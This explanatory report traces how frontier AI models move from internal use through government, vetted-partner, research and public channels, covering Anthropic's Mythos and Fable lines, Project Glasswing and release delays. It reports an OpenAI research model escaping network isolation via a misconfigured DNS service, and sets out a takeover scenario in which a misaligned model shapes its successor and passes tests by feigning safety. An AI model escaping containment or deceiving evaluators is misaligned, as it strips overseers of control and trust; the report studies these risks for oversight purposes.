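# Where frontier AI is developed and deployed: defence, research and consumer channels and their oversight

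## The routes by which a frontier model reaches its users

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. The companies that build them use them first. Government testers and some vetted organisations often get access next, followed by the public, while armed forces and research laboratories get versions under separate terms. Each of these routes, or channels, has its own access rules, safeguards and contract terms. Whether the military channel carries the strongest systems, as many people assume, depends on contracts, release dates and what "strongest" means.

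The Center for American Progress, an advocacy think tank, defines frontier models in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones of the day. A model can therefore fall behind the frontier simply because a competitor releases a better one. The think tank puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in the lead, and also counts Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI among the developers of frontier models. In December 2026 the leading models are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 series and Google's Gemini 4 series. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining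 Is Paused For Six Weeks*). With gaps that small, a delay of a few months in one channel can leave its users with a model that is no longer at the frontier.

### One set of weights, several products

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training and uses to calculate every answer. Whoever holds the weights can run the model. Only Anthropic and its cloud partners hold the weights of its Claude models, and customers send requests to machines that run them. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so once it is released, the developer can't withdraw it or make users keep the filters around it.

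A customer who pays for a model gets the use of its weights along with safeguards, tools, a computing allowance and a contract. A developer can change any of these and sell the result as a different product. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's announcement of a launch on 9 June, describes two products built on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was released to everyone, while Mythos 5, which had the cybersecurity safeguards lifted, was for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards lifted but the cybersecurity ones still in place.

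Training can build some safeguards into a model's weights by teaching it to refuse certain requests. The safeguards that separate Fable from Mythos are outside the weights, in classifiers, which are separate AI systems that watch for possible misuse. When a classifier flags a request to Fable, an older and less capable fallback model answers instead. The current versions still work this way, and Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) names two fallback models for Fable 5.2, Opus 4.8 for blocked cybersecurity requests and Opus 5 for biology. (Opus is Anthropic's next tier down.) The article also says that companies with an enterprise subscription can use the less restricted Mythos 5.2 for one kind of task, scanning code for vulnerabilities in a product called Claude Security, even if Anthropic has not vetted them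 for Mythos itself.

How much a user loses by having Fable instead of Mythos depends on the task. On a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 scored nearly the same, at 74.6% and 75.3%, according to the benchmark table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. On hacking tasks, the June classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions had no fallbacks, and in those sessions the public was in effect using the restricted model. These are the developer's own measurements, but they fit what one would expect of filters aimed at a few subjects.

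Customers' settings and contract terms do not change a model's weights, but they affect its performance, price and data handling. Customers can choose how much effort the model spends on a problem. Anthropic publishes benchmark scores at the highest effort available unless it notes otherwise, so users on lower settings may not get the same results. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces text up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price, at $16 instead of $8 per million input tokens (word fragments) and $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. By default, Fable customers must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days for safety monitoring, and those who need all processing to happen inside the United States pay 10% more.

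### From training to general release

The usual order of events is training, internal deployment, government access, restricted release and general release.

Training begins with pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data, and continues with further rounds that shape its behaviour. Next comes internal deployment, which Apollo Research's *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) defines as making an AI system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it. Its distinguishing features, according to the paper, are that internal versions may run under weaker safety constraints than public ones, that only some or all of the company's staff have access, and that the company can apply the model to work such as automating its own research. Delaney and Acharya (2025), in *The Hidden AI Frontier*, wrote that each of the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini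 spends months in internal use before release. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, cites a report by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, that Anthropic already had a newer internal model when it released Mythos 5.2, though the two were fairly close in capability.

Government access in the United States rests on an order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. Under the Federal Register's text of *Executive Order 14409* (2026), developers can choose to give the government access to a model with strong cyber capabilities for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". The law firm Fenwick notes in *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* that the public typically has to wait for the partner phase as well, so ordinary customers may wait more than 30 days.

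A restricted release gives the model to selected outside organisations, while a general release opens it to anyone who accepts the terms and pays any charge. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 moved through these last stages quickly. The company showed the government its plans and the model's capabilities. At the government's request, it then launched the model on 26 June 2026 with only a small group of trusted partners, whose participation it had shared with the government. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress. Anthropic took longer with its Mythos line, whose first model went to a handful of organisations in April. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) put the interval before a public version at less than three months.

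Developers usually follow these stages in order, but they can merge them or stop partway. In November, Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to everyone and Mythos 5.2 to vetted users on the same day, so restricted release happened alongside general release instead of before it. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic has paused model launches and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Finishing one stage doesn't commit a company to the next, which is one reason Amodei wants the law to apply at several of them. The Japanese outlet Mynavi News reports in *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) that his proposal would require developers to assess a new frontier model's risks when training starts, when internal use starts and at general release.

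### Why military and research use branch off

Military access to frontier models runs on its own timetable, so it does not belong at the start or the end of this sequence. A military user who wants a model for secret work needs a copy that runs on a classified network, a government network for secret information. The software must first be accredited, meaning approved as secure for that network, and the developer and the defence ministry must agree a contract that sets out what the model may do. This process can start from a model that has been on public sale for months or from one that the public has never seen.

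The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that NSPM-11, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, directs national security agencies to cooperate with AI companies so that their staff can widely use the most advanced frontier models. This instruction doesn't establish which models those staff actually use, and neither does government access before release. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, helps to assess new models under the June order, but the access that developers grant for this purpose comes with limits on use and disclosure, and testing a model for a month doesn't mean that staff have it for daily work.

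Contracts can also fail while a model remains available to the public. The Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, and for much of that time anyone with a subscription could use Claude.

Research use forms a separate route because it draws on nearly every stage at once. Anthropic's protein designers worked with Mythos 5 inside the company, and Anthropic says it sped up parts of drug design about tenfold. Biologists elsewhere have to apply for access to a version without the biology filters. A physicist can usually just subscribe to Fable 5.2, since the filters mainly cover biology and cybersecurity. Two laboratories using "scientific AI" may therefore be working with quite different versions of the same model.

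### What a model can do, what a user may do, and what the model can reach

Comparisons between channels tend to conflate model capability, permitted use and connected tools. Model capability is what the weights can do with enough computing power and no filters. Permitted use is the share of that capability that safeguards and contract terms allow a given user to draw on. Connected tools are the data, software, memory and machines that the user can link to the model.

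For high-risk security tasks, a vetted team using a weaker model is better off than a member of the public using a stronger one. Fable 5.2 is stronger than Opus 5.5 on most of the tests that Anthropic publishes. But when a member of the public asks Fable 5.2 for help with such a task, the answer comes from the older Opus 4.8, whereas a security team that has passed Anthropic's vetting can use the advanced cyber capabilities of Opus 5.5.

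Tools matter about as much. When Anthropic had Fable 5 play the card game Slay the Spire, being able to keep notes in files improved its performance three times as much as it improved Opus 4.8's. In the company's protein work, Mythos 5 matched or beat skilled human operators when it had protein-design and bioinformatics software. Such results measure the model and its tools together, so they are weak evidence of how the same model would perform in a chat window without them.

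A weaker model with better tools can be more useful than a stronger model without them. In a hypothetical case, a wholesaler has paid 40 of its 4,000 supplier invoices twice and wants the money back. The finance director has the stronger model, but only in a chat window with no access to the company's files. She pastes in 400 invoices, which happen to include 4 of the double payments, and the model finds all 4. A clerk has the weaker model, connected to the company's ledger and able to run code. It misses one double payment in ten, but it finds 36 because it checks all 4,000 invoices.

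An armed force with an older model linked to intelligence that nobody else holds could do things that no consumer can do with a newer model. Conversely, a ministry may have the newest model on a network so closed that the model can reach almost nothing. A military unit's remarkable results with AI are therefore not by themselves evidence that it has a better model, and a list of the models on a classified network does not show what its users can do with them.

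### Oversight, transparency and visibility

How much outsiders can learn about a channel also does not determine how much they can do about it. External oversight is the power of someone outside both the developer and the user to inspect a use and require changes. Transparency is disclosure by those who build or use a model, to the public or to an official body. Public visibility is whatever the public can find out, whether or not anyone chose to disclose it.

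On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government restricted access to it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To comply, the company switched both models off for all customers. The government eased the controls at the end of the month, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 worldwide (Fortune, 2026). The directive worked because Anthropic held the weights; an open-weight model could not have been switched off centrally. Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern behind the directive.

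Developers provide transparency by publishing system cards, which are reports on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards. The card for Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, for example, includes operational problems that expert teams reported when they used the model in biology trials. A system card gives its readers no power over the model. Disclosure may also be limited to an official body. Earlier agreements gave the US standards agency, NIST, access to major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, but the Congressional Research Service points out that they did not provide for public transparency about the testing.

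The public can learn about a company's internal models by accident. In July 2025 a staff member of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting body of the US government, leaked access to at least 52 internal models of Elon Musk's company xAI, which Delaney and Acharya cite as a security failure. The leak revealed that the models existed, though xAI had not decided to disclose them, and it gave no outside body any say over how the company used them.

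## Use inside the developer before release

A frontier model's first users work for the company that trained it. Some test it for faults and dangerous abilities, and many others use it in their ordinary jobs, mostly to write software and run experiments. Google was already generating more than a quarter of its new code with AI in 2024, Apollo Research reports. Google also trained an assistant for its engineers, Gemini for Google, on proprietary data and, according to Delaney and Acharya, keeps it for internal use.

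Staff also use unreleased models to build better ones. Delaney and Acharya wrote that by August 2025, leading laboratories were exploring how AI could generate training data, make training more efficient and design reward models, which score a new model's answers while it learns.

How much this speeds up a developer is hard to establish. Four researchers from METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and reported on 5 November 2026 that the company's AI development was moving very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI models. They measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests, which may not reflect progress on vaguer research problems. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. Outsiders therefore cannot yet check the estimate themselves.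 Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, agreed that AI is speeding up its research but said it was hard to tell exactly how much.

### What sets internal use apart

Apollo Research names three features of internal use: lower safeguards, privileged access and privileged applications. When the group published its paper in April 2025, it had little evidence of how companies behaved in practice. It noted that no public information showed whether they ran their internal models with incomplete guardrails.

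A laboratory has a reason to lower a model's safeguards, because it can't find out what the model can do if the model refuses. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) gives the example of "helpful-only" image generators, which developers train to satisfy any request, with no refusals or filters.

More recent disclosures from OpenAI suggest that its internal safeguards differ from the public ones in kind as well as in strength. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, sets out different protections for each stage of a model's life. During research, the company contains the model in a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment. For internal deployment, it relies on close monitoring and on alignment tests, which check whether the model behaves as its developers intend. It adds protection against misuse when it deploys the model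 externally. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi summarises the company's system card and writes that the controls on staff use of the GPT-6.2 models were similar to those on customers.

System cards have so far given few details about how developers use models internally before release. The section on internal deployment in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is less than a page long. Another section, of about five pages, uses internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to forecast how the model might misbehave after release.

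Some failures happen before a model reaches the staff. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model still in training exploited a badly configured DNS service, part of the internet's addressing system, and gained limited internet access from a network meant to be isolated. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology site IT之家. The company has built a "Control Room" that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI responded in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

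Privileged access means that only insiders, and sometimes only a small group of them, can use the model. METR warned that employees might misuse a powerful model for ideological or practical reasons, and that society probably doesn't want a few people to decide in secret how to use it. Apollo Research recommends several levels of access based on need, possibly with security clearances for the highest. It counts AI systems among the possible insiders, because a company can let one model use another.

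An internal model can also have unusual access to the company's systems. IT之家 reports that OpenAI's staff can connect one to the wider internet, the messaging service Slack, and the company's code and infrastructure. Customers can connect a model to their own systems, but not to the machines that will train its successor. Delaney and Acharya warn that a sabotaged or misaligned model with such access could pass subtle biases on to later models, where they would accumulate.

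AI research is the most important privileged application, although developers no longer have it entirely to themselves. thezvi reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November 2026, is OpenAI's first externally released model to reach the "High" level on its scale for AI self-improvement. Customers can therefore use a capable research assistant, but they don't get the code, data and computing power that OpenAI's own researchers can use with it. Anthropic has begun trying to keep this application for itself. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from late June 2026, reports that the company has started adding safeguards against the use of its public models for frontier AI research.

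### How long the public waits

The gap between internal and public models can mean how long the public waits for a given level of capability, or the difference in capability on a given day. Outsiders can sometimes work out the wait from published dates, but they can rarely measure the difference in capability because that requires testing a model they can't use.

The best-documented wait is for Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models. *Beware delaying public deployment* reports that staff began using a first version on 24 February 2026. Anthropic announced the model 42 days later, on 7 April, and gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing, a programme for securing important software. *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues, similarly reports "at least six weeks" of internal availability. Anthropic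 released a model of the same class to the general public on 9 June, after another 63 days, so the whole wait was at least 105 days.

Fable 5, the public model, was a successor to Mythos Preview, so the 105 days measure how long the public waited for a class of capability, not how long Fable 5 itself spent inside the company. Even after 9 June, the public could not use the hacking ability that had led Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back, because Fable 5's filters blocked it. The US export control directive then interrupted access until the end of June, so lasting public access began a little over four months after the first internal use.

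Amodei's account of the delay is consistent with these dates. In an October post quoted in *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary from Tech Trenches, he wrote that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result.

The time between first internal use and release is harder to measure in other cases. In August 2025 OpenAI had an unreleased model that had performed at gold-medal level on the problems of a leading mathematics competition. Delaney and Acharya expected its release to be months away, but their forecast doesn't establish when staff started to use it. The article's general estimate of months in internal use also covers Google's Gemini models, but it gives no dates for any particular version. Google built Gemini for Google for its own engineers, so a measure of time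 before release doesn't apply to it.

A model may never be released to the public. OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, reports Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. OpenAI had published the system card for GPT-6 Astra only 25 days earlier, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Customers therefore had a newer Astra within about two months, so following GPT-6.1 alone would overstate how long the public lagged behind the company.

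A wait of several months need not mean a large difference in capability, as the closeness of Mythos 5.2 to Anthropic's newer internal model suggests. The difference also depends on the speed of progress. If Anthropic's development has become twice as fast, a lead of 105 days now represents about as much progress as a lead of 210 days did before. This conversion is rough because METR's figure is uncertain, but it means that faster progress could leave the public further behind even if a company kept the same release schedule.

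### Anthropic's measures of November 2026

In September 2026, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, and that developers should slow down so that efforts to prevent harm could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, proposed legislation and described three limits that Anthropic had adopted on its own.

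Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. In the passage quoted by StanislavKrym, Amodei said that the company had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it had at the time, and that no incident had prompted the decision. The delay could grow if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, mainly from teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

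Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models until its filters against misuse improve. Fable 5.2, released three weeks earlier, stayed on sale.

As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research that aims to make future models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. Amodei wants the law to require every frontier developer to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days. He hopes to prevent AI models from building increasingly capable successors with no human involvement or understanding.

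The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results for the training delay and for waiting periods of different lengths. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) reports a separate run of the group's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). In the table below, the superintelligence figures come from Gould and Bostock and the rest from Lifland.

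| Measure | What it would postpone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
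| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has such a small estimated effect because Anthropic's other research continues in the meantime. The 14-day wait has a larger effect because it recurs with every new model, so each generation starts contributing to the next a little later. It still slows the company less than a complete two-week stop would, since researchers keep using the best model already in use, which Gould and Bostock describe as only slightly behind.

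These figures depend heavily on the model's assumptions. Lifland reports medians from wide ranges of outcomes and thinks the estimate for the training delay is slightly too low. The figures for the 14-day wait are based on Anthropic maintaining it throughout the period of rapid progress, although it has promised only an experiment. Both sets of figures come from the same model, so their broad agreement is little evidence that the model is right. Even so, both sets are far below the "extra year or two" that Amodei described in September as enough to reduce the risks greatly.

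Outsiders also have few ways to check whether Anthropic keeps to its limits. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining, and that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research. There is some independent reason to believe the delay is real, because the company's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", and a false statement there would carry legal risk. Anthropic has promised six METR staff employee-like access, and they may be able to observe whether researchers respect the 14 days.

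The three measures affect the gap between insiders and the public in different ways. Starting the next model later slows the improvement of Anthropic's own best model. The 14-day wait restricts what staff may do with a new model, but only briefly. The pause on general releases widens the gap, because the company's researchers can still use each new model after two weeks while the public has to wait.

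### The argument over delaying release

Supporters of delaying release argue first from the risk of misuse. Once a model is generally available, criminals can use it too, and a developer that doubts its filters can avoid that risk by waiting until they improve. Delaney and Acharya add that the delay can serve as an "adaptation buffer". Cybersecurity firms could use an unreleased model to find and repair weaknesses in software before attackers get anything comparable.

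This benefit depends on who has the model during the delay. Defenders can't repair much with a model that only its developer can use, so most of them got no help from Mythos Preview during its first 42 days of internal use. The buffer only really began when outside organisations received the model in April. The benefit also lasts only until a competitor releases something similar, which may take no more than a few months. If the competitor's model has open weights, attackers can run it without any filters.

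Critics reply that some of the most serious risks begin before release. METR lists theft of the model, misuse by employees and AI systems that pursue goals their developers never intended. Testing a model before it goes on sale cannot prevent harm that has already happened inside the company. A developer can end the risks of public access or internal use by stopping either one, but thieves can steal a trained model's weights even if nobody is using it. Delaying release may make the theft more valuable, since a stolen model is worth most when nobody else has an equivalent.

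*Beware delaying public deployment* extends this case to AI systems that could take over from humans. Suppose a company uses an unreleased model to automate its research, and the model has goals its developers didn't intend. The model could shape its successor to share those goals. By the time anyone tests the successor for public release, the company may depend on it, and it may be capable enough to pass the tests by pretending to be safe. A check at release would come too late, so the company would need to intervene before using the first model for research. The essay recommends against delaying public release unless developers also slow down development and internal use.

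The essay also gives a reason that doesn't depend on such a takeover. Officials, scientists and the public have less chance to learn what AI can do and prepare for it if the best models stay inside a few companies, and those companies gain power over everyone else. Outside researchers also lose the chance to study the most advanced systems and use them for safety work.

OpenAI's September incident supports the general point about timing, because the model that got round the network isolation was still in training and a longer wait before release would have made no difference. There is much less evidence for the takeover argument, which assumes AI that can run a company's research by itself. METR's finding of faster progress at Anthropic falls well short of that. According to Mother Jones, the consensus even among researchers who fear such extreme risks is that they are a few years away, not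 a few months. The essay itself says that models at the level of Mythos did not pose a significant risk of global catastrophe.

The public can still learn about a model during a delay. Mythos Preview was unannounced for 42 of its 105 days, but for the other 63 people could read about it and some organisations could try it. A government that wanted to know how well AI could attack software did not have to wait for Fable 5. According to the essay, limited outside access misses most of the benefits, because people understand a model's abilities better when large numbers of them use it. That seems right for everyday uses, which nobody can list in advance. It is less convincing for a specialised danger such as hacking, where a small group of experts may learn more from a model than millions of ordinary users would.

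Early release also has a serious downside, as the critics acknowledge. Competitors can use a new public model in their research or train their own models on its answers, a technique known as distillation. Both would speed up AI development generally and shrink the leading company's advantage. *Beware delaying public deployment* treats this as plausibly the biggest drawback of public release. A safeguard that blocks AI research might reduce the problem, but then only the developer's own staff could use the model for that research.

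A developer may have mixed motives for delaying a release. Apollo Research expects companies to release less over time to keep an advantage over their competitors, particularly if AI can do the work of scarce and expensive researchers. A company that holds a model back for safety looks much the same from outside as one that wants to keep a useful tool to itself. What the company does during the delay gives some indication of its motive. If it is worried about misuse, it can share the model with defenders, and if it is worried about the model's own behaviour, it can limit how staff use it.

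The case for delay is strongest when the danger is specific, defenders have access and the wait is short. Software vulnerabilities fit these conditions because a company can repair a flaw once it knows the flaw exists. Biological weapons are harder to defend against, but refusing dangerous requests harms defenders less in biology than in software, so good filters may help more there than a few months of delay. The benefits of delay become doubtful over longer periods. *Beware delaying public deployment* accepts that delay probably reduces misuse in the near term, but calls the effect unclear over one to five years and likely harmful after that.

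For models that could nearly or fully automate AI research, the same essay proposes that companies reverse the usual order and release a model to the public before using it for their own research. A waiting period like Anthropic's would allow this, because the company could start selling a new model during the 14 days when its researchers may not use it to develop a better one. But while the pause on general releases lasts, the company's researchers will still get new models before the public does.

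## Early access for vetted organisations

Anthropic announced Project Glasswing on 7 April 2026, when many of its partners had already been using Claude Mythos Preview for several weeks. The partners used the model to find and fix faults in software that many other people depend on. Anthropic chose these partners itself, but has since replaced its invitation list with an application process. OpenAI and Google run similar programmes.

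### Why Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), that Mythos Preview could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker crash a program, steal data or take over a machine. Within a few weeks, the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human guidance. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

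Attackers could use the same skill. Anthropic had no filters good enough to prevent that and planned to try new ones first on a less dangerous Opus model. It also expected other developers to catch up soon (in June, it estimated 6 to 12 months). It therefore kept the model from the public to give defenders a head start. The independent developer Willison (2026) agreed with this decision on launch day in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

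### Who got in and on what terms

The announcement names eleven outside partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access, but the announcement does not name them.

Partners could scan their own code and open-source code, test finished programs without the source code, and run penetration tests (simulated attacks) on their own systems. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about three times the price of today's Mythos 5.2.

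The launch announcement does not describe how Anthropic would monitor the partners' use. Under the current terms, described on Anthropic's product page *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos users must by default accept the same 30-day data retention as Fable customers. Automated systems flag suspicious use, and people can review it. Anthropic stores no data from some exempt organisations, so it would have less evidence if somebody misused one of their accounts.

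### More than 10,000 vulnerabilities

By 22 May, roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

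Outsiders can't check most of the partners' 10,000 findings, because the software industry usually keeps the details of a flaw private until users have had time to install a fix. Anthropic gave a fuller account of its own, separately counted scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview rated 6,202 flaws as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real, but only 1,094 (62.4%) deserved the high or critical rating. The update does not explain who graded the partners' findings. If the partners relied on the model's ratings, which were often too high in Anthropic's scan, the number of serious flaws may be much smaller.

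Repairs were much slower. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had repaired 75. A serious flaw took two weeks to repair on average. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. By contrast, companies using Claude Security with Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, repaired more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code. The open-source projects would have benefited more from extra people to check and repair flaws than from a stronger model.

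### How much better Mythos was at hacking

Some people doubted that the model justified such precautions. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion "fear-based marketing" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*). A critic quoted by Marcus in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (11 June 2026) and reached different conclusions about the model's ability to find flaws and its ability to exploit them.

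An attacker has to both find a flaw and exploit it. Finding one might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory. Exploiting it means working out an input that corrupts the memory in exactly the way needed to crash the program or run the attacker's own code.

Epoch AI measured exploitation ability by combining about fifteen benchmarks into one score and comparing models over time. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some earlier comparisons had put the two models level because testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview that was weaker than the one Glasswing partners received, and because both models scored close to the maximum on several older tests.

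Much of the measured jump came from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported the development of two others. The fourth came from the UK government's AI Security Institute, so it deserves more weight as independent evidence. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the institute reported a significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks. On one simulated network, Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model completed it.

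The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Epoch AI found that the number of high and critical vulnerabilities disclosed by 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing had also paid for extensive searching, and an older model with the same funding might have found many of the same flaws. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited code library, had reportedly used several AI scanners before Mythos Preview. The new model found one minor flaw there and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model was more advanced than the earlier tools. This one case can't show whether it is, because those tools had already searched curl so thoroughly that it may have had few flaws left to find.

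Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered. Both save people time. For example, a working exploit proves that a flaw is real, so nobody has to investigate a doubtful report.

The mixed findings give some support to Anthropic's decision. Defenders outside Glasswing could already find many flaws with generally available models, while Mythos Preview had its largest lead in the skill attackers most needed.

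### From invitation to application

On 2 June, Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided they met its security requirements. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes the new group as more varied than the first, with members from power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware. For most partners, the company estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

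Mythos 5 followed a week later, alongside the filtered Fable 5, and was only modestly better at hacking than Mythos Preview. Three days later, the US export control directive cut off the Glasswing partners along with everyone else. Anthropic then restored access to Mythos 5 with the government's approval, starting with a set of US organisations.

In August Anthropic began sharing some of Claude Mythos 5's abilities without giving people direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when users can steer the model themselves. Claude Security customers therefore get a list of flaws in their own code, with suggested repairs, but cannot ask Mythos to write an attack. Anthropic also began working with security companies to put Mythos inside their products on similar terms.

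Anthropic opened a larger application programme on 6 October and moved Glasswing's members into its top tier. The company's guide, *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as responding to attacks, analysing malware and checking whether a reported flaw is real.
- Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits.
- Specialized Access covers authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments.

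Every tier includes Mythos 5.2, the current restricted model, with filters that vary by tier. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to answer within two days. Six months earlier, Mythos had been open to about 50 institutions.

Vetted users no longer need Mythos for strong hacking abilities. Anthropic reported that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on a test of simulated cyberattacks, compared with 61.7% for Mythos 5.1, the restricted model released in September, and 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. Approval for cybersecurity work does not remove the biology filters. Biology has a separate programme, which IntuitionLabs described in September as invitation-only.

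### OpenAI and Google's programmes

OpenAI started vetting cybersecurity users in February 2026, two months before Glasswing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, while organisations joined through a limited partnership scheme. In April the company added GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its public model that refused fewer security requests. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) points out that OpenAI wanted to give defensive tools to many verified users, whereas Anthropic had admitted a small group.

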